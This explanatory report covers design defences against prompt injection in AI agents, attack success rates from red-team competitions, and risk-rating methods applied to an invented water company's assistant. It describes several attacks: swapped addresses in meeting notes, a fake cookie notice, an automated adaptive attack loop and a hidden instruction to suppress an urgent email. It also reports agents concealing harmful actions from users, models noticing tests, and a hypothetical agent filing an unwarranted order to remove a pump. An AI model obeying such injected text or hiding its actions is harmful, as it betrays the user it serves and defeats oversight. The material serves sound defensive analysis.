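In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, identified a more serious flaw and proposed a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025) discusses their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. Suppose an attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes with their own.

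1. The privileged model sees only the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
title = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

2. CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the first line. It tags the notes with their source and with who may read them.
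3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the title and the attacker's address. The interpreter records that both values came from the notes.
4. The interpreter fetches the document and tags it too.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the security policy for that tool. The policy might require a recipient whom the user already trusts, or one who may already read the document. The attacker's address fails, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

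The dual-model pattern has no step 5, so it would have sent the document to the attacker. The attacker only had to change a value that the plan used, not the plan itself.

CaMeL calls its tags capabilities, after the idea Hardy recommended for the confused compiler. Hardy's capabilities grant a right to use a file, whereas CaMeL's tags record where a value came from and who may see it. Both let code check whose authority an action relies on.

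Someone has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies. The system will also ask the user to approve a new contact's address even when it is legitimate, and a user who approves such requests all day may stop reading them. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection.

The attacker could also leave the address alone and change the title. If the policy allows Bob to read both documents, he receives the wrong one.

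### Labels on every piece of data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that doesn't need a complete plan at the start. The model chooses one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent, but every piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data. When the system combines two pieces of data, $x$ and $y$, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and its readers are the people who may read both:

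$$\text{readers}(x, y) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

Suppose the agency's staff and a tenant may read an inspection report, and the staff and the landlord may read a letter about selling the flat. Only the staff may read a message that draws on both, so the assistant can't send it to the tenant.

FIDES checks two policies before it runs a tool. It runs a tool with serious consequences only if the call is trusted, meaning no untrusted data influenced it. It sends a message only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it. The second policy limits what an attacker can learn by hijacking the agent, but doesn't prevent the hijacking. Designers can relax the first policy for particular inputs, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing the message to quote a web page.

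If the model read an untrusted email directly, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides such text in a variable, as the dual-model pattern does, but lets the model see any data that wouldn't lower the conversation's label.

### What hostile text can still do

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses the dual-model pattern mathematically. An injection can't add a tool call to a fixed plan, but it can corrupt an answer that the plan then uses. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant emails today's schedule to the user's boss. A hostile calendar entry can rewrite the email without being able to change the recipient. The roofer's hidden instruction would still work, because the staff asked for a summary and would get a slanted one.

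An attacker can also influence which branch of a plan the agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A plan for visiting a website usually includes a step for closing the cookie notice. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and clicking it took the agent to a site the attacker controlled. The click was in the original plan, so the separation couldn't prevent it.

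Branches can also leak information. Suppose a plan emails one contractor if a tenant is in arrears and another if not. The contractor who gets the email can work out whether the tenant is in arrears, even if the message doesn't mention it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a plan of this kind that leaks private notes despite CaMeL-style tags, because the tags track the data but not the choice of branch. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks in FIDES. Preventing them would mean blocking nearly every tool with publicly visible effects once the agent has used a tool that may read private data.

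The protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL. The user wanted to send a colleague a Slack message summarising job applicants' details. A coordinating agent got the details from a database agent, and the quarantined model summarised them. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to a notification agent. A hostile instruction in the database also ended up in that request. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and its planner added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

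Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass untrusted values through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read. In their tests, this cut the attack success rate from 0.2% to zero. They had switched off CaMeL's data policies, and a policy on recipients might have blocked the email to the outside address.

### The cost in completed tasks

Most of the measurements use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, with attacks hidden in the data that the agent reads. Costa and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than a basic agent under the same policies. But the policies halved the basic agent's completion rate, from 84% to 42% averaged over the four kinds of task. FIDES completed 50%, which is still 34 percentage points below the basic agent with no policies.

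In return, the number of successful attacks fell from 152 to zero. This was partly because the researchers had labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. A real firm has to guess which fields an attacker will use.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared five designs on 15 models that anyone can download, most of them small. In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the agent's own model writes rules or a plan of permitted steps, and code enforces them.

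| Design | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

When a model writes the rules about what to allow, a bad rule lets an attack through, but when it writes a program, as in CaMeL, a bad program usually just fails to run. Programs failed to run in up to 68% of attempts, depending on the model.

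CapLite, the researchers' own design, takes this job away from the model. Code determines from the tools' descriptions which actions could do harm. The model must commit to any such action it plans to take before it reads anything, and the code allows the action only if the user's request states the recipient, the amount and any other detail that decides whom or what it affects. Bob's address is in the notes rather than the request, so CapLite would not send him his document without asking the user. Nobody answered such questions in the tests, so these tasks counted as failures, but they made up only 8–12% of the total. Most failures were caused by small models planning poorly.

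CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on professional tasks that several agents share, the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The security benefit may also be smaller for such models. On the researchers' version of AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the test couldn't show any improvement. The researchers warn that attackers who adapt to the model would probably succeed more often.

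The designs work best when a tool has well-defined inputs. An email tool has a field for the recipient, which a policy can check. A click gives the policy only a screen position to check, and a shell command can send data out in many different ways. Foerster and colleagues' agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on computer tasks, and its plans needed about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo.

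*INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the main idea of CaMeL to a coding agent that writes shell commands. Neither clearly reduced attacks, and Progent cut the number of completed tasks by 64–75% on three of the four models where this was measured. Both versions were simplified, so the full systems might do better. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), by contrast, reworded attacks leaked data in 33% of tests against a model trained to resist injection, but in no tests when a CaMeL-style design kept the secret away from the part of the system that read the web page. A list of permitted destinations also stopped every leak, but it blocked legitimate traffic too.

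### When the next step depends on the email

One objection to these designs is that some tasks can't be planned in advance. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever is due today on their to-do list, the planner has to read the list before it can plan the work. Costa and colleagues' classification implies that about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are of this kind. These include only 2 of the 40 office tasks but 7 of the 16 banking tasks, so how much this matters to a firm depends heavily on its work. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required it to read a file and follow the instructions inside.

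Probably no design can make tasks like paying bills entirely safe. A user who tells an agent to pay whatever amount is on a bill gives the bill's writer some authority over the bank account. The writer of a false bill gets the same authority unless something outside the bill shows that it's false.

The designers' main reply is that the planner rarely needs the whole text. Suppose a user asks the assistant to add a meeting to the calendar if an email requests one. FIDES can have the quarantined model check for a request and restrict its output to yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading the contents. A hostile email can still create a false meeting, but it can't make the assistant forward the inbox. The planner can also have the quarantined model choose from a short list of actions,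 such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding the email or sending an out-of-office reply.

This seems a good solution for routine work. The letting agency could let a repair request determine only whether a plumber, an electrician or a roofer is sent, and the worst result would be an unnecessary visit. But Costa and colleagues left out restricted answers when they tested FIDES, so their results don't show how many more tasks it would complete with them.

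Foerster and colleagues reply that computer tasks are predictable enough for a planner to write the branches in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede more to the critics. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

### Adoption

Developers can already use one of these designs, FIDES. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that it was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. According to the announcement, most agents in use relied on a defensive system prompt or a hand-written list of permitted actions. The release makes FIDES easier to adopt, but it doesn't show how many developers use it.

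Google says that the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that checks whether each action proposed by the agent in its Chrome browser serves the user's goal. According to Google Cloud, the critic can veto an action and receives only a description of it, so text on a hostile web page can't reach the critic directly. Chrome also limits the agent to websites relevant to the task. However, the agent's main planner still reads web pages, and Google acknowledges that this leaves it vulnerable to injection. The critic is also a language model, so its veto is less dependable than a rule in ordinary code.

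## How often attacks succeed against current models and defences

The laboratories' case for letting a model read email from strangers depends on how often the model follows hostile instructions. Researchers usually report this as an attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. The same model's rate can be reassuring or alarming depending on what they count.

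### What a success rate counts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Participants still found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The success rate per attempt is the figure to use for one careless attacker, but a firm that expects a persistent attacker should use the share of scenarios in which an attack worked.

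Attack success rates also depend on how success is defined. Dziemian and colleagues usually counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those, so the official attack success rate against it is 8.5%. This rate excludes attacks that the agent disclosed, although forwarding a user's contracts does harm even if the agent reports it.

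Success rates also depend on whether the attacker can adapt. Many published rates come from a fixed set of hostile prompts, which makes tests easy to run and repeat. But developers can tune a defence to prompts like these, and a real attacker who fails with one wording will try another. AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, comes with a standard attack template. The template never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, but a program that could revise its text after each failure succeeded in 75% of cases.

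### Twelve defences broken in 2025

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, made this kind of comparison for 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules, and the rest target prompt injection. On AgentDojo, the researchers used an automated search:

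1. A language model drafts several hostile texts for a particular task.
2. The software puts each text into the data that the agent reads, and runs the agent.
3. A second model scores from 1 to 10 how close the attack came and comments on what happened.
4. The software keeps the best and most varied texts, shows some of them to the first model with their scores, and repeats the process for up to 800 queries.

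They ran it on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Sandwich defence | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 75% |
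| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON (second run with a dummy request) | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack scored 0% against GPT-5 Mini in every row. Against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search typically found a working attack in 13 queries.

Training models to resist injection did no better than the other defences. Meta-SecAlign, which was trained this way, let through 5% of fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues had seen the same thing with image classifiers, where training on attacks prepared in advance gave little protection, but generating new attacks against the current version of the model during training did help. OpenAI's GPT-Red works this way, so the study is weaker evidence against OpenAI's training than against training on attacks prepared in advance.

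The researchers also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and people attempted, while at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the people, because there were often hundreds of them and only one run of the search. The best individual who attempted all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75%.

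The attackers had some unusual advantages, since their search could see the classifiers' confidence scores and nobody blocked it after fifty suspicious attempts. Nasr and colleagues also left out designs such as CaMeL, because an injection was bound to fail against them in most of the chosen tasks. Their results therefore cover defences that rely on a model or classifier to recognise an attack, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

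### The large competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest competition, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts caused policy violations, a success rate of about 3.4%. Every model violated every targeted policy at least once. When the organisers replayed a selection of the attacks, most models violated nearly all the policies within ten queries. The attempts included both attacks typed by the user and indirect injections, which worked more often.

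Dziemian and colleagues tested only indirect injection. Their 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded in 8,648 (3.2%). In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that call tools (4.8%) than against those that operate a computer through its screen (3.1%) or write code (2.5%).

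Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. General ability explains little of this difference, and the developer's training seems to matter more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. None of the saved attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One attack template contained text saying that the agent was in a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

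Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn. An attacker who can exchange several messages with the agent might do better. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off. In the one model tested both ways, reasoning made attacks somewhat less successful.

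### Rates for the 2026 models

Newer models resist attacks far better than older ones. On one external benchmark of 19 scenarios, about 18% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. By April, the success rate against Claude Mythos Preview was 0.1%, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results. The table gives further rates for models released in 2026.

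| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing | 129 scenarios | 0% |
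| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per query | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | Average per query | 0.21% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, the Fable 5 figure from the agency Digital Applied (2026), and the Opus 5 figures from the news site The Decoder, all reporting on Anthropic's system cards. OpenAI found that its models resisted 96.23% and 99.79% of attacks, and the last two rows convert these figures to attack success rates. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called the underlying model the company's most robust yet on the outside injection benchmark. That implies an attack success rate below 2.0%, if the test hasn't changed.

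These are large improvements, but the rates may make the models look more secure than they are. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against GPT-Red's attacks and then used GPT-Red to test it. Half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that was not used in training, and results on those are a better guide to how the model will handle new attacks. Gray Swan, a security firm, ran the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, and 2,679 of its successful attacks became a benchmark. If Anthropic's figures are based on those saved attacks, they are closer to results from a fixed test than from a contest with live attackers.

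An attack success rate of zero may also not last. Opus 4.6 resisted every coding attack in February, but Digital Applied reports a success rate of 2.09% against the later Opus 4.8. The newer model may be less resistant, but a stronger attacker or harder scenarios seem more likely explanations.

Anthropic and OpenAI both released newer models in November, and these rates may not carry over to them. OpenAI found some regressions in jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller counterpart and adjusted both models in response, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Claude Fable 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2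 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, injections could succeed more often in an ordinary inbox than in the laboratory.

### What repetition does to a low rate

As with the hundred hostile emails at 2% each, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts, each with probability $p$, is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

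A rate of 1% gives about 63% after 100 attempts. For the two OpenAI models the results are:

| Rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 32% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 2% | 19% | 88% |

An attacker needs about 18 times as many attempts against GPT-6 Astra to have the same chance of success. This is a real improvement, especially if someone is monitoring the inbox.

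Attempts are often not independent, though, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It predicts that 200 attempts at 17.8% each would almost certainly succeed, but the success rate against Opus 4.6 without safeguards reached only 78.6%. Presumably some of the scenarios were very hard to break. Suppose that half of a firm's tasks are immune and attacks on the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each task, the attacker has broken about 43% of the tasks, not the 63% that the formula predicts.

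Learning from failures raises attackers' success rate over time. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants as a group didn't improve much. For several models, however, the success rate rose partway through, perhaps because a participant had found a technique they could reuse in other attacks.

An attacker's chance of success probably depends most on whether they can rehearse. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker can therefore test attacks on their own account and send only one that worked. If it works half the time, sending it in two emails gives a 75% chance that at least one succeeds.

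Those reruns used the same conversation, whereas a real attacker has to guess what else is in the victim's context window. The right value of $p$ for a determined attacker is therefore between the published average and one half, depending on how closely they can copy the victim's setup. A popular assistant with standard settings is easy to copy, and the same email may work on many of its customers, so their risks are not independent either.

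### Attacks outside the laboratory

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) examined how often people attempt prompt injection in practice by searching Common Crawl, an archive that takes in 2–3 billion web pages a month. Google's software searched for typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Its Gemini model then classified each passage as suspicious or as part of an article about prompt injection, and people checked the results.

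Most of the injections Google found were not very dangerous. Some site owners had hidden jokes that change an assistant's tone, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business. One tried to lure unwanted AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections aimed to steal data, and several sites had commands to delete all the files on the reader's machine. Google thought these unlikely to work and saw few signs of the advanced techniques researchers published in 2025. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that the security firm Forcepoint published evidence of real attacks in the same week.

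Google's method was better at finding crude attacks than subtle ones. A search for typical phrases would probably miss a web page written like the EchoLeak email, which seemed to address an employee. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private email, where an attacker can target a particular victim.

Google's scan of web pages could detect attempted injections but could not show whether any agent followed them. Publicly confirmed damage is much rarer than attempts. Prompt injection ranks low in OWASP's incident counts, and neither EchoLeak nor the altered release of Cline is known to have caused serious harm. On this evidence, an ordinary firm's chance of a serious loss has been low so far.

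The evidence is incomplete, however. Most of the successful attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition left no sign in the agent's final answer, so a victim of such an attack may never report it. Attackers may also have had little reason to try while few agents could move money or reach valuable data.

### Which deployments the rates could justify

The letting agency's expected loss used an invented failure rate of 0.5%. With GPT-6 Astra's measured rate and no monitor, 200 hostile emails a year at £5,000 per success would cost

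$$200 \times 0.0021 \times £5{,}000 = £2{,}100$$

This is well below the £20,000 of staff time that the assistant saves. But if ten of the emails came from someone who had rehearsed the attack, and half of those worked, they alone would cost £25,000. The agency's decision therefore depends mostly on whether anyone would put that much effort into attacking it, which the published rates don't measure.

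The attack success rates seem low enough for an assistant whose mistakes are minor and reversible and that would not be worth a tailored attack. Such an assistant could sort public enquiries, draft replies for staff to check, or write code on a machine with no passwords or private data. The rates do not justify relying on the model alone where a single successful attack would be unacceptable, as with large payments or an administrator's login.

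A bank that wants at most a 1% chance of a breach over 1,000 independent attempts would need an attack success rate of about 1 in 100,000 per attempt, roughly 200 times lower than GPT-6 Astra's. This would be difficult to demonstrate. If $m$ independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about $3/m$. The bank would therefore need about 300,000 attempts without a success, more than Dziemian and colleagues' participants made against all 13 models together. By the same rule, Opus 5's perfect score in 129 browser scenarios is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of such scenarios.

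A test on that scale could change the conclusion if the attackers included skilled people as well as software, knew how the defences worked and could rehearse on the bank's own setup. If their attacks failed over a long run of attempts, it would be reasonable to trust a model with considerably more than drafts and enquiries, at least until the next update. But a single attack that worked reliably across the current models would undermine even the modest deployments, unless something other than the model limited the loss. Dziemian and colleagues hope to repeat their competition every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models, which could reveal such an attack.

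## Rating systems by the harm their failure would cause

Whether a firm can accept a given attack success rate depends on how much harm one successful attack would do. The oldest way to decide which systems are critical is to rate them by that harm alone. The rater assumes that a system has failed, or that an attacker controls it, and works out how bad the consequences would be.

As an example, an invented water company supplies 200,000 people and has four systems. Pump control runs the pumps and sets the chlorine dose. Billing holds customers' accounts and bank details, and ticketing holds fault reports and work orders for the repair crews. The fourth system is an assistant built on a language model. It reads customer email and maintenance tickets, searches a copy of the sensor records on the office network, and files work orders. It has no connection to the pumps.

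### The US federal method

US federal agencies use FIPS 199, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), to rate their systems on a three-level scale by how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could do.

| Level | Effect on the organisation | Financial loss | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Performs its main functions, but noticeably less well | Minor | Minor |
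| Moderate | Performs its main functions, but significantly less well | Significant | Significant, but not life-threatening |
| High | Cannot perform at least one main function | Major | Deaths or life-threatening injuries |

An agency first rates each type of information in the system and writes the result as a security category (SC). One of NIST's examples is a power plant with a control system that distributes electricity to a military base. The category for its sensor readings is

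$$SC_{\text{sensor data}} = \{(\text{confidentiality}, \text{NA}),\ (\text{integrity}, \text{HIGH}),\ (\text{availability}, \text{HIGH})\}$$

NA means "not applicable", because disclosing the readings would do no harm. The control system also holds routine administrative records, which rate low on all three properties. For the system as a whole, each property takes the highest rating among the types of information. NIST calls this the high water mark. It gives

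$$SC_{\text{control system}} = \{(\text{confidentiality}, \text{LOW}),\ (\text{integrity}, \text{HIGH}),\ (\text{availability}, \text{HIGH})\}$$

In the example, the plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because a breach could also reveal how the system itself works.

FIPS 200, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), applies the high water mark again, this time across the three properties:

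$$\text{Impact level} = \max(\text{confidentiality},\ \text{integrity},\ \text{availability})$$

The control system is therefore a high-impact system. Its impact level determines which of three sets of security controls, called baselines, the agency has to start from.

Both standards are still current. NIST lists only the February 2004 version of FIPS 199, and its *News & Updates* shows no revision of either standard between late July and early November 2026. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for federal use, replaced its Low, Moderate and High labels with Classes B, C and D in 2026 and added a transitional Class A, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Agencies must still rate their own systems under FIPS 200, as FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains. An agency that builds an assistant on a Class C model service therefore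 can't use that class as the assistant's rating.

The water company could rate its systems like this:

| System | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Overall | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump control | Moderate | High | High | **High** | A wrong chlorine dose could kill |
| Billing | Moderate | Moderate | Low | **Moderate** | Theft of bank details |
| Ticketing | Low | Moderate | Moderate | **Moderate** | Crews miss urgent repairs |
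| Assistant, rated alone | Low | Low | Low | **Low** | Staff can do its work themselves |

The assistant keeps only drafts, search results and a log of its actions. The company reasons that a leak of these would embarrass a few customers, that staff would correct a bad draft, and that they could read the email themselves if the assistant were down. All of this is defensible as long as staff do check its work. (Rating the assistant by what it can reach, which is a different approach, gives a different answer.)

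FIPS 199 makes a low rating more likely because it rates a system by the information in it. In a footnote, NIST accepts that running programs also need protection and could have their own ratings. It leaves them out for simplicity, assuming that the information ratings already cover the worst case. That assumption is reasonable for a filing system, but the assistant can send a repair crew to a pumping station, and a rater who lists only the information the assistant keeps will miss that.

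### How long the organisation can cope

Three levels are too coarse to decide what to repair first after a flood or an attack. A business impact analysis gives a finer answer by measuring how long the organisation could manage without each system. NIST's contingency planning guide divides the work into three steps:

1. List the essential functions that the system supports, and work out what an outage would do to each and how long the organisation could tolerate it.
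2. Identify what it would take to resume them, including staff, equipment, software, data and other systems.
3. Decide the order in which to restore the parts of the system.

The analysis produces three figures. Maximum tolerable downtime is how long a function can stop before the harm becomes unacceptable. The recovery time objective is how long a particular system can be down, and it's normally shorter, because staff have to catch up once the system is back. The recovery point objective is how much recent data the organisation can accept losing.

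Suppose that the water company can go 24 hours without dispatching repairs, and that staff would need six hours to enter the orders they took on paper. Ticketing must then be running again within 18 hours:

$$18 \text{ hours to restore} + 6 \text{ hours to catch up} = 24 \text{ hours}$$

If the company can tolerate losing only an hour of work orders, it also needs to back them up every hour. Faster recovery costs more, so managers must weigh the price of a standby system against the cost of a longer outage. The US government sets the limit for functions that its agencies must keep going in an emergency. Agencies must resume them within 12 hours and be able to sustain them at another site for up to 30 days.

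The assistant looks unimportant on this measure too. Staff managed without it last year, so the company might set its maximum tolerable downtime at a week. That figure will shrink if the company cuts its customer service team because the assistant is working well. NIST advises that an organisation may need to repeat the analysis as a system's design changes. An organisation that uses an assistant should probably also repeat it when staffing changes.

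### Starting from the events an organisation could not survive

Consequence-driven engineering begins with a few disasters instead of a list of systems. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed the method after its researchers concluded that utilities could never patch every vulnerability. Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, traces it to a $300,000 project in 2016 and a first trial with the utility Florida Power and Light. The method has four phases:

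1. **Consequence prioritisation.** A team of engineers and security staff picks out the events that would be catastrophic for the organisation.
2. **System-of-systems analysis.** It maps the equipment, suppliers and procedures behind each event.
3. **Consequence-based targeting.** It works out what an attacker would need to know and do to cause the event.
4. **Mitigations and protections.** It changes the equipment or the process so that a cyber attack can no longer have that physical effect. Where this is impossible, it looks for signs of the attack and limits the damage.

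Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, tell the team to assume that the attacker is already inside, has every password, understands the equipment and has ample resources. The team then ranks events by impact and mostly ignores their likelihood, so it does not need to estimate how often a language model follows instructions from untrusted sources.

The team first sets a threshold, such as an outage that costs more than $1 million to repair. It lists events that would cross the threshold, including accidents and natural disasters, and drops any that nobody could cause through a computer. It then scores each remaining event from 0 to 5 on several criteria. If $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight that the organisation gives it, the severity is

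$$\text{Severity} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k 5\, w_k}$$

Freeman and colleagues score a real accident at a power plant, where a loss of power shut down the control system. The lubricating oil pumps failed to start, and the steam turbine was badly damaged as it slowed down. Repairs cost $12 million and lost income came to $30 million.

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
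| Area affected | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Duration | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Breadth of the attack | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Confidence in the restored system | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Safety | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **38 of 70 (54%)** |

The $42 million loss counts as only medium, because a high cost in this scheme means possible bankruptcy.

A weighted total can hide a disaster that is severe in only one respect. An event that killed someone but scored zero on everything else would get 10 points out of 70, or 14%, and a team that pursued only events above 50% would drop it. Raising the weight on safety from 2 to 3 would increase the score to only 20%. FIPS 199 would rate the same event high. Freeman and colleagues let each organisation choose its own criteria and weights, so a water company could add a rule that keeps any event likely to kill someone on the list.

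For the invented company, one such event is supplying unsafe water for several days. The obvious cause is a false chlorine setting in pump control, and a dosing pump too small to deliver a harmful amount would prevent an overdose whatever the software did. But the team should also work out how anyone would find out that the water was unsafe. The company relies on sensors, laboratory samples and customers' complaints, and the complaints now go through the assistant. The assistant has a low rating, but its failure could help prolong the worst event on the list. To reduce this risk, the company could send a person a copy of every email about taste, colour or illness.

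Starting from possible disasters also narrows the search for what to secure. Oberhaus describes a natural gas company that wanted to know how an attacker could cut off enough gas to affect power stations. The team analysed thousands of miles of pipeline and identified a handful of compressor stations and digital assets to secure. The laboratory had completed more than 35 training and security engagements by July 2025. Both the pipeline case and this count come from the laboratory itself, and the count doesn't measure how many attacks the method has prevented.

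The industrial security consultant Dale Peterson thinks the full method is most valuable to organisations that are new to securing control systems or that want its documented rigour. Peterson (2021) suggests others could use a two-step process, which also begins by identifying the high-consequence events a cyber attack could cause.

### What a language model makes hard to rate

All three methods assume that someone can say what a system does. That is easy for a billing system, but staff can ask an assistant about anything. The water company bought its assistant to handle email, and six months later an engineer may be asking it which valve isolates a burst main, without anyone having made a decision that would prompt a new rating. The information in the system also changes, because customers choose what to write. A hospital might email a list of patients who depend on a steady water supply,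 and the assistant would then hold medical information that the original rating didn't cover.

An agent can also take actions that no designer listed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may chain tools together in unexpected sequences and turn minor errors into major problems. Suppose the company's assistant detects that a pump's sensor has sent no readings for a day. It finds an old ticket about a faulty sensor, concludes that the pump is out of service, and files an order for a crew to remove the pump. Its designers approved both searching tickets and filing work orders, but they probably never considered that the assistant might file an order because of what it found in a search.

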